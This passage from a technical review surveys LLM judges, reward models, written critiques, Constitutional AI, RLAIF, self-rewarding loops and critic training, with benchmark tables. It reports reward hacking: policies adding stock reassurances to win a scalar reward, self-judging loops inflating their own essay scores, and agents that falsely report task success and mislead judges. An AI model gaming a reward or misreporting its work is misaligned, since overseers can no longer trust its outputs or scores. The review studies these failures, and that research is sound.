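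Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, found the same pattern on a different task. They collected 1,019 recordings of AI agents using websites, phones and desktop computers. People labelled whether each agent had completed its task, and 27 models judged the same thing. More thinking raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points for Qwen3-VL-8B, 0.9 for Qwen3.5-397B, 0.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.4 (about four recordings) for Claude Opus 4.6.

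The two Claude results compare very high reasoning effort with the maximum, rather than thinking with no thinking, so a small difference is unsurprising. GPT-5.5, one of the most accurate judges, improved from 89.0% at medium effort to 90.4% at extra-high. The weaker Qwen3.5-397B gained less from thinking, so the benefit doesn't fall as smoothly with judge strength as Sun and colleagues suggest. All these differences are also small compared with the judges' own randomness. Running the same judge again on the same recording, with random sampling, changed 6 to 9% of verdicts.

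Both studies prompted every judge to write a justification before its verdict, even with thinking turned off. They therefore measured what extra thinking adds to a judge that already writes a critique, and neither shows that strong judges can do without critiques. To measure what the critique itself adds, researchers would also have to ask the strongest models for a verdict alone.

Longer reasoning also helps little when the judge relies on the wrong evidence. In OSReward, two thirds of the errors came from accepting an unfinished task. The judges relied heavily on the agent's own written record. Removing the agent's thoughts and actions from the input lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, while changing which screenshots the judge saw changed accuracy by less than half a point. An agent that falsely reported success could therefore mislead a judge whose critique repeated the claim. On a subset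 of 284 hard cases, the best judge scored 69.7%, the same as calling every run a failure.

### Choosing what to examine

A judge can also waste its reasoning by spreading it over too many criteria. Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) call this "judgment diffusion" in *Think Twice*, and designed a two-turn judge called BR-RM (branch-and-rethink reward model) to prevent it.

1. It picks a few criteria from a fixed list of nine, such as factual accuracy and safety, and notes possible problems in each answer.
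2. It rereads both answers in light of those notes and gives a verdict. The prompt also ranks the criteria for each type of task, so that correctness comes before clarity on a factual question.

For the question about Schrödinger's cat, the model might pick factual accuracy in the first turn and note that one answer mentions entanglement. In the second turn, it would check whether entanglement is the right concept.

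Jiao and colleagues trained the judge BR-RM with GRPO. They subtracted 10 points for a wrong verdict and 100 for a missing or malformed turn. Without the format penalty, the judge learned to skip its reasoning and write only the verdict, and its accuracy fell. Rewarding only correct verdicts was not enough to keep this judge writing critiques, even though they made it more accurate.

Removing the second turn lowered the 14-billion-parameter judge's score on RMB, a broad benchmark of preference pairs, by 3.7 points. Keeping two turns but removing the choice of criteria lowered scores by up to 2.8 points. Because that version also reads everything twice, a second reading alone can't explain the benefit of choosing criteria. Adding a third and fourth turn made the judge less accurate. Jiao and colleagues suspect that with repeated checks, it began to report errors that didn't exist.

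Multi-Crit provides an outside test of judgment diffusion because Xiong and colleagues also asked judges to decide all the criteria in one response. GPT-4o's accuracy on open-ended prompts fell from 69.6% to 64.9%, as judgment diffusion predicts, but GPT-5's rose from 68.5% to 70.4%, so some judges can evidently handle many criteria at once.

Jiao and colleagues also compared BR-RM with published reward models of every type. The table gives a selection.

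| Model | Type | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70B | scalar | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 |
| Skywork-Reward, 8B | scalar | 92.5 | 70.1 | 69.3 |
| Eurus-RM, 7B | scalar | 82.8 | 65.9 | 68.3 |
| Skywork-Critic, 70B | short critique | 93.3 | 71.9 | 65.5 |
| GPT-4o | short critique | 86.7 | 72.5 | 73.8 |
| JudgeLRM, 7B | long reasoning | 75.2 | 64.7 | 53.1 |
| RRM, 32B | long reasoning | 91.2 | 84.0 | 70.0 |
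| BR-RM, 8B | two turns | 91.0 | 85.0 | 71.8 |
| BR-RM, 14B | two turns | 92.1 | 85.9 | 74.7 |

A scalar model has the highest score on RewardBench, 3 points above the larger BR-RM. On RM-Bench, which tests for small errors, it is 15 points behind. Writing out the reasoning seems to help most when the judge has to find a specific mistake.

Short critiques gave no consistent advantage over scalar scores. Skywork-Critic is almost nine times the size of Skywork-Reward, which comes from the same developer. It scores only 0.8 points higher on RewardBench and 1.8 points higher on RM-Bench, and it scores 3.8 points lower on RMB. JudgeLRM, a small reasoning judge, scores lower on all three benchmarks than Eurus-RM, one of the weaker scalar models.

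Jiao and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps only above 14 billion parameters. Their own results contradict this, since their 8B judge beats the 32B RRM on two of the three benchmarks. The models in the table also differ in their starting points and training data, and most of the scalar models date from 2024, so the table can't isolate the effect of critiques. Jiao and colleagues' experiments on the number of turns are better evidence because the versions they compare share a base model.

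### Criteria that mislead

Tulu3-8B became a worse judge when it used its own rubrics. To find out why, Kawabata and Sugawara measured how far each rubric shifted the judge's confidence in the better answer. On the hard pairs from RM-Bench, most rubrics hardly changed that confidence, so either the judges ignored the rubrics or the rubrics were too poor to help.

They then had GPT-5 score five rubrics for each pair from 1 to 5, and selected 300 pairs with at least one good rubric (4 or 5) and one bad one (1 or 2).

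| Accuracy (%) | No rubric | Good rubric | Bad rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B | 50.3 | 58.5 | 39.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0 | 74.7 | 49.3 |

The judges clearly followed the rubrics, and a bad rubric made both judges less accurate than guessing. This is some of the most direct evidence that the content of written criteria affects the verdict. But it overstates how much good criteria could help in practice, because GPT-5's grade depended partly on whether a rubric separated the better answer from the worse one. A high grade could simply mean that the rubric favoured the right answer.

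The remedy, which gives *C2* its name, is "cooperative yet critical" reward modelling. It trains one model to write better rubrics and another to reject bad ones. Neither needs human-written rubrics or a stronger model. For each training pair, the base model writes 16 rubrics, then judges the pair without a rubric and again with each one. Kawabata and Sugawara compute a margin for every judgment,

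m = log p(better answer wins) - log p(worse answer wins)

where p is the probability the judge gives to each verdict. A rubric counts as helpful if its margin is above both zero and the margin without a rubric. It counts as misleading if its margin is below both.

Suppose the judge gives the correct answer about the cat a 60% chance without a rubric, which is a margin of 0.41. The rubric "Does the answer name the right concept?" is helpful because it raises the chance to 80% and the margin to 1.39. The rubric "Does the answer discuss the paradoxes of quantum mechanics?" is misleading because it favours the long wrong answer, lowering the chance from 60% to 30% and the margin to -0.85. A third rubric that lowers the chance to 55% is neither helpful nor misleading, because the judge still picks the right answer.

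The most helpful and most misleading rubrics for each pair then serve as training data. DPO trains the rubric writer to prefer the helpful one. GRPO trains the judge to label a rubric as helpful or misleading and then give its verdict, with separate rewards for a correct label and a correct verdict. On a new pair, the judge follows the rubric if it labels the rubric helpful, and otherwise judges again without the rubric.

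Average accuracy rose to 58.3% for Tulu3-8B and 78.5% for Qwen3-8B, 3.3 and 3.8 points above the same models trained to judge without rubrics. Both versions started from the same 5,000 preference pairs, so the gain seems to come from better use of the labels. Extra computation is an unlikely cause, because the judges' untrained rubrics also required it and gave little or no benefit. Kawabata and Sugawara also claim that C2 lets an 8B judge match the accuracy it gets with rubrics from a model four times larger. That holds for Qwen3-8B, but Tulu3-8B remains 12 points short.

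C2's labels have the same weakness as outcome-only training. A rubric that rewards length is labeled helpful on every pair in which the longer answer happened to win, so the judge learns to rely on it.

### What critiques cost

Suppose one training step uses 128 prompts and the policy generates eight 500-token answers to each, for a total of 1,024 answers and 512,000 tokens. The table shows how much text a reward model would have to generate to score them.

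| Reward model | Judgments | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 1,024 | 0 |
| One critique of each answer, 500 tokens | 1,024 | 512,000 |
| Every pair of answers, 500 tokens | 3,584 | 1.8 million |
| Every pair in both orders, 500 tokens | 7,168 | 3.6 million |
| 32 critiques of each answer, 500 tokens | 32,768 | 16.4 million |
| Every pair, 8,192 tokens | 3,584 | 29.4 million |

Critiquing each answer once doubles the text that the models write in a step. Comparing every pair with long reasoning takes 57 times as much text as the policy's answers. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *CE-RM* that larger groups make this worse because the number of pairs grows with the square of the group size. Eight answers form 28 pairs, and sixteen form 120. A judge larger than the policy also needs more computation per token.

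Speed differs even more, because a model can read a whole answer in parallel but has to write one token at a time. Jiao and colleagues measured 0.015 seconds per judgment for a 7B scalar model and 9.5 seconds for the 8B BR-RM on two H100 processors. Without batching, the scalar model would take about 15 seconds to score the 1,024 answers, and BR-RM would take over nine hours to judge the 3,584 pairs. Batching shortens both times. They argue that judging can also run alongside the policy's training, which avoids delays but still uses processors.

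Judging an agent's run involves a long record and several screenshots. Sun and colleagues put the cost of judging their 1,019 recordings once with Claude Opus 4.8 at $86, or about 8 cents each. At that rate, judging alone would cost about $86,000 over a thousand training steps with 1,024 runs each.

Developers can train a cheaper judge on a strong judge's outputs once instead of paying to run the strong judge at every step. Sun and colleagues trained OS-Shepherd, a 9-billion-parameter judge, on about 97,000 examples of reasoning and verdicts from strong judges, using only recordings on which those judges agreed. They then briefly trained it with reinforcement learning, mostly on runs that falsely appeared successful. Accuracy rose from 76.7% to 86.1%, at a cost of $1.36 for the full set of recordings. Training on a stronger model's outputs spoils an experiment on whether critiques help, but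 it can still be a sensible way to build a cheap judge.

### Does benchmark accuracy predict usefulness in training?

This overhead is justified only if a more accurate judge produces a better policy. To test this, Kawabata and Sugawara trained policies with DPO, using either C2 or the judge without rubrics, and compared the results.

| Gain from C2 (points) | Judge accuracy | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
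|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B | 3.3 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

Both policies improved, but the policy improved less where judge accuracy rose more. The stronger model may have had less room to improve.

The ranking of reward models can also depend on the benchmark. Three reward models built on Gemma-2-27B and trained on much the same data rank in opposite orders on RewardBench and on the checkable pairs in Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). Hu and colleagues list the results for CLoud and DeepSeek-GRM, and the scalar model's scores come from DeepSeek's own comparison.

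| Accuracy (%) | RewardBench | PPE, checkable correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 81.7 | 66.7 |
| CLoud | 82.0 | 62.4 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one run | 86.0 | 59.8 |

A developer would choose the judge that writes the most based on RewardBench, but the scalar model based on PPE. The developer would have to train a policy against each to find out which is better. RewardBench 2 has the same limitation, since Malik and colleagues found that its top scorer could still produce a poor policy in reinforcement learning.

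Hu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that judges' benchmark scores overstate their value in reinforcement learning. They attribute this to two features of current judges. Most compare only two answers at a time, and many write new criteria for each answer. If a judge scores a short answer for accuracy and a long one for depth, the two scores aren't comparable. Such inconsistencies are less likely to matter in a benchmark with two answers per prompt than in reinforcement learning with groups of eight or more.

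They tested the second point by giving Alibaba's Qwen3-Max three sets of instructions.

| Accuracy (%) | RewardBench (2 answers) | RewardBench 2 (4 answers) | RM-Bench (6 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explicit criteria | 90.0 | 76.7 | 79.8 |
| New criteria for each answer | 90.3 | 78.8 | 81.5 |
| One set of criteria per prompt | 90.6 | 79.8 | 83.0 |

The advantage of shared criteria over separate ones grew with the number of answers, from 0.3 to 1.0 to 1.5 points. The benchmarks also differ in difficulty and content, which may explain some of that trend.

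Their own judge, CE-RM-4B, writes criteria from the prompt alone and then scores each answer from 0 to 10. In training, it writes four sets of criteria per prompt and scores each of the two answers twice under every set. The reward for a set is the share of score comparisons in which the better answer scores higher. If the correct answer about the cat gets 8 and 6, and the wrong one gets 5 and 7, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four comparisons, so the criteria get a reward of 0.75. Each evaluation also gets its own reward. The one that gave the correct answer an 8 gets 1, because 8 is higher than both of the wrong answer's scores, and the one that gave it a 6 gets 0.5. Preference labels can therefore train the criteria and the scoring separately, without anyone supplying correct scores.

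CE-RM-4B learned from only 5,700 pairs in this stage and scored 89.0% on RewardBench, 74.6% on RewardBench 2 and 69.7% on PPE's checkable pairs. Hu and colleagues also report larger improvements in policies trained against it. Of the two faults they identify, comparing answers in pairs makes training slower and more expensive but need not make the rewards wrong. Inconsistent criteria could make them wrong, because the judge might score one answer in a group higher than another only by applying a different standard to it.

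## Critique and revision in training with AI feedback

Most of the judges described so far learned from human preferences and wrote critiques only to score answers better. In training with AI feedback, a model writes the preference labels, critiques or revisions in place of people, so a critique can change the data a policy trains on. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, an early and influential example, uses critiques to revise answers and can also use written reasoning to label them.

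### Revising answers under a principle

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train an assistant that declines harmful requests and explains why, without any human labels about harm. People supplied only short principles, 16 for each of the two stages, and a few worked examples. The starting model had been trained with human feedback only to be helpful, so it would assist with almost any request.

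The first stage has five steps.

1. The model answers a prompt meant to provoke harmful content.
2. A program picks a principle at random, and the model criticises its own answer under that principle.
3. The model rewrites the answer in light of the critique.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, with a new random principle each time, until there are four revisions.
5. The developers take a fresh model, trained only to predict text, and fine-tune it on the prompts and the revised answers.

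In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. When asked how this answer is harmful, the model writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. Its revision advises against the idea and warns of legal trouble. The fine-tuning data contains the request and the revision but not the critique, so the new model learns to give the revised answer straight away.

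Bai and colleagues did this for 182,831 prompts, of which people had written about 42,500 and a model the rest. They also mixed in helpful answers to 135,296 ordinary prompts to keep the new model useful.

### Whether the critique is needed

The model could also skip the critique and just rewrite its answer to remove harmful content. Bai and colleagues compared the two methods by scoring the revisions with a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on human judgments of harmlessness. Revisions that followed a critique scored higher with small models, but only slightly higher with large ones. In the experiments described earlier, extra thinking also helped weak judges most.

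*Reward Engine* (2026) makes a similar point about later methods that revise answers using written feedback. Citing work by Stechly and colleagues, it notes that gains credited to critique can come just from prompting the model again.

The comparison covers only harmlessness, and Bai and colleagues warn that their reward models become less reliable at high scores, which could hide a difference between good revisions. They used critiqued revisions in all their later training, so they never compared policies trained on revisions written with and without critiques.

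Bai and colleagues also read samples from the 52-billion-parameter model and found that its critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. In one published sequence, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The first critique correctly states that the answer gives practical advice on committing a crime, and the first revision advises against theft and suggests food banks. The second critique calls this revision perfect, but the model rewrites it anyway, with hardly any changes. The third critique states that the answer should mention that theft is illegal, which it already does. The fourth states that mentioning illegality may be too intense for young children, although the conversation has not involved children, and the last revision removes the point about the law.

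The first revision made nearly all the useful changes here, and Bai and colleagues saw the same in most of their examples. The average harmlessness score kept rising over all four revisions, while the helpfulness score fell.

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" keeps the critique step partly because it may make the model's reasoning more transparent. Inaccurate critiques weaken this argument. If a critique describes a fault that isn't there and the revision is still better, the critique can't fully explain the improvement. This stage also doesn't reward the model for critiques that lead to better revisions, whereas later methods that train critics by reinforcement learning do.

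### Labels in place of human preferences

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model reads the conversation, a randomly chosen principle and the two answers, marked A and B. Its label consists of the probabilities it gives to A and B, scaled to add up to 1. The developers train a scalar reward model on these labels and on human labels for helpfulness, then use it to train the policy with reinforcement learning.

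Suppose that one answer to the wifi request (A) explains the privacy problem and suggests asking the neighbour for a guest password, while the other (B) just refuses. One of the real principles asks which answer a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. If the feedback model puts 70% on A, the loss for this pair is

-[0.7 log σ(d) + 0.3 log σ(-d)], where d = r(x, A) - r(x, B)

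This loss is lowest when σ(d) = 0.7, at a score gap of d = log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. The loss from the start of this reference treats A simply as the winner, so it would always push the gap wider. Bai and colleagues found that graded labels gave much better results than labels of 0 and 1.

The feedback model can also reason in writing before it chooses. On 438 test comparisons of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, this clearly improved the accuracy of the larger models. Averaging over five samples of reasoning improved it slightly more.

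But the reasoning made the labels overconfident. The reasoning usually includes a choice between the two answers, so the final letter only repeats that choice and gets a probability close to 0 or 1. A label of 99% sets a target gap of 4.6, even when another sample of reasoning might have favoured the other answer. Policies trained on such labels learned to give more extreme answers.

Bai and colleagues therefore limited the probabilities to between 40 and 60%. A label of 99% becomes 60%, and the target gap shrinks to 0.41. A range of 20 to 80% had helped slightly, and the narrower one helped more. However, the limit also turns 61% and 99% into the same label. Since nearly all the raw probabilities were extreme, the reasoning still determined which answer was preferred but no longer affected how strongly. Sampling several pieces of reasoning for each pair and averaging the results would restore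 some of that information, but would take several times as much computation.

Crowdworkers rated the final policies more harmless than both the first-stage model and models trained on human labels about harm. Written reasoning made the policy slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with human labels is not entirely fair. When they collected those labels, workers often rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". In the new tests, they told workers to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones, so some of the lead may come from the changed instructions.

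Training for too long made the answers worse. Some became too harsh towards the user, and many included stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". One reply to a question about whether white people are superior to other races rejected the idea, then assured the user that they were "valued and worthy". A reassuring sentence might well win a single comparison, but the reward model scores each answer separately, so it cannot detect that the policy now adds the sentence almost everywhere. This is reward hacking against a scalar reward model, and the principles behind its labels did not prevent it. Rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, as did using all 16 principles for the labels, though Bai and colleagues judged the effect on answers only by reading samples.

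### How much reasoning improves AI labels

In a more systematic test of AI labels, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google, 2023) compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with the same training on human labels. The labelling model, PaLM 2 Large, compared each pair of answers in both orders, and the results were averaged. On summaries, human raters preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the starting model 71% of the time, and the policy trained on human labels to the starting model 73% of the time. On helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. Answers were harmless 88% of the time with AI labels, 76% with human labels and 64% for the starting model.

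These results show that AI labels can replace human ones on such tasks. To test whether written reasoning improves the labels, Lee and colleagues counted how often the AI label agreed with a human one. The table shows a selection of their prompts.

| Agreement with human labels (%) | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 76.1 | 67.8 | 69.4 |
| Basic instructions, with reasoning | 77.5 | 69.1 | 70.6 |
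| Detailed instructions | 77.4 | 67.6 | 70.1 |
| Detailed instructions, with reasoning | 78.0 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Detailed instructions, two worked examples | 76.3 | 67.3 | 71.6 |
| Detailed instructions, two worked examples, with reasoning | 76.8 | 67.4 | 69.2 |

Without worked examples, reasoning raised agreement by 0 to 1.4 points. With two examples, it lowered agreement on harmlessness by 2.4 points, and the best harmlessness labels (72.1% agreement) came from a prompt with two examples and no reasoning. The claim in the paper's introduction that reasoning "consistently improves" agreement is therefore too strong. Each task had 3,000 to 4,000 test pairs, so each figure has a standard error of about 0.8 points, and the smaller differences could be due to chance.

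The size of the labelling model mattered far more. On summaries, agreement was 62.7% for the smallest PaLM 2, 73.8% for a middle size and 78.0% for the largest. Sampling several pieces of reasoning and averaging the resulting labels lowered agreement, whereas Bai and colleagues had found that it helped slightly.

This test also leaves little room for improvement in a labeller that already scores 76%, because people agreed with one another on only 73 to 77% of the summary pairs in an earlier estimate. PaLM 2 is far weaker than current models and, unlike later judges such as RM-R1, had no training in reasoning at length.

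Lee and colleagues also tried a version with no separate reward model. The labelling model rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, and the reward is the average of the ten scores weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives a score of 7 a probability of 50%, 8 a probability of 30% and 6 a probability of 20%, the answer gets 7.1, which the system rescales to lie between -1 and 1. Raters preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from a policy trained with a reward model that had learned from the same small labeller's preferences.

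One reason may be that the labelling model, unlike a reward model trained on the starting policy's answers, doesn't go out of date as the policy changes. The labeller's score comes from the probabilities it gives to ten numbers, so this policy improved on AI feedback without written critiques of its answers. On helpful conversation, the labeller and the starting policy were the same model, and the trained policy still beat the starting one 66% of the time.

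### Models that judge their own answers

A model that can improve by training on its own ratings could, in principle, repeat the process and also become a better judge. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) built such a loop from Meta's Llama 2 70B. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. An earlier version of the model had written the judgments, and they kept those whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as people had.

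In each round, the model writes four answers to a new prompt. It then judges each answer three times, each time writing a justification of up to 100 words and a score out of 5. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores form a preference pair, and DPO trains the model on these pairs. The updated model writes and judges the answers in the next round.

| | After fine-tuning | After one round | After two rounds |
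|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (%) | 9.9 | 15.4 | 20.4 |
| Pairs judged as people judged them (%) | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| Average answer length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

Self-training made the model a slightly better judge, although none of the new training pairs were examples of judging. But most of its skill came from human data. Training on the 1,630 judging examples raised its agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7% of pairs, and the two rounds of self-training then raised it to 81.7%. The wording of the judging instructions made an even bigger difference. The 65.1% figure came from a prompt that awards points one by one for qualities such as relevance and coverage. With a prompt that offered five levels of quality to choose from, the same model agreed with people on only 26.6% of pairs.

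The answers more than doubled in length, and the win rates came from GPT-4's judgments, which may favor long answers. Gains were also small in mathematics and reasoning. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes earlier self-rewarding methods as poor at mathematics and has the model judge individual steps of a solution instead.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), from another group with members at Meta, tried to fix both the growing length of answers and the judge's lack of training. One 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model writes seven answers to each prompt, judges each answer 11 times, and then acts as a "meta-judge" that compares its own judgments. For each prompt, the meta-judge compares judgments of the answer whose scores varied most. It compares them in pairs and in both orders, and an Elo calculation turns the results into a ranking. DPO then trains the model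 to prefer the best judgment to the worst.

To control length, the system treats answers with scores near the top as equally good and picks the shortest as the winner. It picks the longest of the answers near the bottom as the loser. A setting ρ decides how near is near enough, with the top group starting at

(1 - ρ)·S_max + ρ·S_min

where S_max and S_min are the highest and lowest scores. Suppose that a long explanation of Schrödinger's cat scores 4.6, a short one 4.5 and the worst answer 2.0. With ρ = 0.1, the top group starts at 4.34, so the short explanation wins. The meta-judge also favoured longer judgments, and the researchers had to filter out pairs in which the preferred judgment was too long.

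With this control, answer length stayed near 2,000 throughout. The table shows length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, starting from 25.5% after fine-tuning.

| Length-adjusted win rate (%) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding with length control | 26.9 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
| Meta-rewarding | 27.9 | 32.7 | 35.5 | 39.4 |

The first row is useful evidence about self-rewarding in general, because the model improved by ten points without writing longer answers. The case for the meta-judge is less clear. It supplied training data only in the first two rounds, and by the third its lead had shrunk to 0.6 points. The lead of 4 points appeared in the fourth round, after two rounds of training on answers alone. A better judge could have a delayed effect, but with only one run of each method, the lead could also be due to chance.

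A meta-judge also shares the judge's blind spots. If the model has learned the false claim that the cat illustrates entanglement, it will approve the wrong answer as a judge and then approve that judgment as a meta-judge. Neither step uses human labels after the initial fine-tuning.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives theoretical guarantees for loops of this kind, but the reward in its training procedure is the model's log probability for its own answer. The guarantees therefore don't show that written judgments, which can be wrong in other ways, would improve a model.

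### Kimi K2 and checkable tasks

Moonshot AI added an outside check to this kind of loop when it trained Kimi K2. The company's page for Kimi describes a "self-judging mechanism" in which the model acts as its own critic on tasks with no checkable answer, such as writing a research report.

K2 first learns to judge answers from public and private preference data. During reinforcement learning, it writes several answers to an open-ended prompt, then compares them in pairs using rubrics. Some rubrics state the assistant's general values, some target known forms of reward hacking, and Moonshot's staff write others for particular kinds of task. As the critic, K2 can weigh most rubrics against its own judgment, but developers can make some mandatory.

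K2 also trains on mathematics, code and other tasks whose results a program can check. Moonshot keeps updating the critic with K2's fresh answers to these tasks. If the critic prefers a solution that fails its tests, for example, the test results can correct that judgment, whereas a purely self-rewarding loop would have nothing to correct it. Because the answers come from the current policy, the critic also adapts to changes in how the policy writes.

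Moonshot argues that better judgment on checkable tasks carries over to subjective ones. This is plausible for skills such as following an argument or noticing when a response violates an instruction, but passing unit tests seems less likely to teach a critic that a message of sympathy sounds cold. The results for Meta's 70-billion-parameter judge J1 give some reason for doubt, because its training helped far more on pairs with checkable answers than on human preferences.

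K2's rubrics against reward hacking suggest that Moonshot expected the policy to exploit the critic. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes rubric-based rewards as a recent extension of AI feedback to tasks without verifiable answers. A written standard guides the judge in these systems, as in the second stage of Constitutional AI. K2's policy learns from the critic's rankings rather than from revised answers.

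### Scores that rise while quality does not

The main danger of using one model as both writer and judge is that its scores can rise while its answers get no better. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) observed this without training anything in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. They had one model act as both author and judge of college application essays. The judge wrote feedback and scored the essay from 1 to 10, the author revised it, and this repeated five times. They ran the loop on 23 essays by real applicants, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Three human annotators with humanities backgrounds graded each essay using the same rubric, and no annotator saw two versions of the same essay.

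GPT-3.5 and the human annotators gave the original essays similar scores. As the revisions went on, GPT-3.5's scores rose well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. The two agreed only on grammar and punctuation, which kept improving. On depth, detail and style, the human scores stopped rising after one revision or fell.

Pan and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 score each essay with the same rubric but without the earlier conversation. These scores stayed close to the human ones, so a general bias toward model-written prose can't explain the inflation.

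The researchers also varied how much of the history each role could see. When the author and the judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores, and the gap was wider with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant, though with only 23 essays in each condition, there may still have been one. The pattern suggests that sharing the history matters more than its length.

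Pan and colleagues attribute the gap to shortcuts that the author and the judge both exploit because they are the same model. That can only be part of the explanation, since they were also the same model in the conditions without a clear gap. A judge that has just recommended more vivid detail, and can see that the author added some, may reward the author for following its advice without checking whether the essay is better.

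Inflation was milder with GPT-4. Its scores were still too high, but the human scores also rose in the later rounds. Both models are now several generations old, and two models are too few to show whether inflation changes with capability.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports the same problem in a different kind of loop. It describes systems for reviewing contracts and code in which one model rewrites prompts and keeps the changes that improve a measured score, often set by a model acting as judge. Scores repeatedly improved without a real gain in quality. Wahi's answer is to let fixed mechanical checks overrule the judge. The report is one engineer's account, with test suites of 9 to 100 cases, and some of the failures came from faulty software around the judge. It did not repeat Pan and colleagues' comparison with human ratings.

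The training loops described above differ from the essay experiment in ways that could help or hurt. Constitutional AI can begin each round of revision with just the prompt and the latest answer, which keeps the shared history short, and Bai and colleagues measured progress with a separate reward model trained on human labels. In self-rewarding training, the judge sees each answer without any earlier conversation, and GPT-3.5's scores in the essay experiment stayed close to the human ones under that condition. But DPO changes the model's weights to favour whatever the judge overrates, so errors can build up from round to round even without a shared conversation, as they can when a policy trains against a separate judge. Yuan and colleagues checked the results by rating answers to only 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They preferred the later models but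 left open whether reward hacking can occur in their loop.

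## Critics trained by whether their advice works

Another way to test a critique is to act on it and see whether the answer improves. This requires no human critiques, and it exposes critiques that reach the right verdict but don't help fix the answer. Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, found that a critic can easily learn to write such critiques. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B on about 10,000 of a stronger model's critiques of maths solutions. On AIME 2025, a competition for American high-school students, the share of solutions it judged correctly rose from 51.8% to 80.6%. But when a policy revised its solutions using these critiques, the share of problems it solved rose only from 14.4% to 15.0%. The critiques often located an error without explaining how to fix it, or just restated the problem.

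Several groups therefore reward critics for successful revisions.

### CTRL: a reward when the revised code passes

In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic called CTRL to comment on code, where tests can show whether a revision works. The critic and the generator, which writes the programs, both start as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, and training changes only the critic.

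1. The generator writes a program for a problem.
2. The critic reads the problem and the program, but not the tests, and writes eight critiques. Each contains an analysis, suggestions and a verdict of correct or incorrect.
3. The generator revises the program once for each critique.
4. The system runs every revised program on the problem's tests. A critique earns 1 if its revision passes them all and 0 otherwise.
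5. GRPO makes the critiques with above-average rewards more likely.

An untrained critic rarely writes critiques that lead to a working program, so Xie and colleagues first taught the critic by imitation. They ran each program and gave the model a hint based on the result, such as a failing input with the expected and actual outputs. The model used the hint to write a critique. They discarded critiques that mentioned the hint and trained the critic to write the rest without seeing the hint.

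The table gives results on CodeContests, a set of hard programming problems. "Fixed" is the percentage of all problems on which revision repaired a failing program, and "broken" is the percentage on which it broke a working one.

| Critic | Rounds | Solved (%) | Fixed (%) | Broken (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.88 | – | – |
| Untrained | 1 | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Untrained, with test results | 1 | 11.76 | 3.88 | 0.00 |
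| CTRL, imitation only | 1 | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| CTRL | 1 | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
| Untrained | 5 | 9.21 | 3.76 | 2.42 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 12.48 | 7.03 | 2.42 |
| CTRL | 5 | 16.24 | 9.21 | 0.85 |

After imitation training, the critic fixed more programs but also broke more, so it was no more useful than the untrained critic. Reinforcement learning prevented most of this breakage. With this training, the critic did as well without test results as the untrained critic did with them.

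The paper's headline figure, a 106.1% relative improvement, is a gain of 8.4 percentage points, from 7.88% to 16.24%, after five rounds. More than four fifths of the problems remain unsolved. Five rounds also take far more computation than one attempt, so the untrained critic's 9.21% is a fairer comparison, and CTRL still beats it by seven points. The gains after five rounds were much smaller on easier benchmarks, from 30.5% to 33.4% on LiveCodeBench and from 77.8% to 78.7% on MBPP+.

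Each round of revision can break a working program, and these errors can compound. Over five rounds on CodeContests, the untrained critic's advice broke 31% of the programs that initially worked, compared with 11% for CTRL. The problem is worse on MBPP+, where most programs work from the start, and five rounds of advice from GPT-4o lowered the score from 77.8% to 74.6%.

CTRL could also help a stronger generator. Five rounds of its critiques raised GPT-4o's score on CodeContests from 20.6% to 25.5%, while GPT-4o's critiques of its own programs brought no gain. On LiveCodeBench, however, GPT-4o scored higher with the untrained critic (35.5%) than with CTRL (34.1%).

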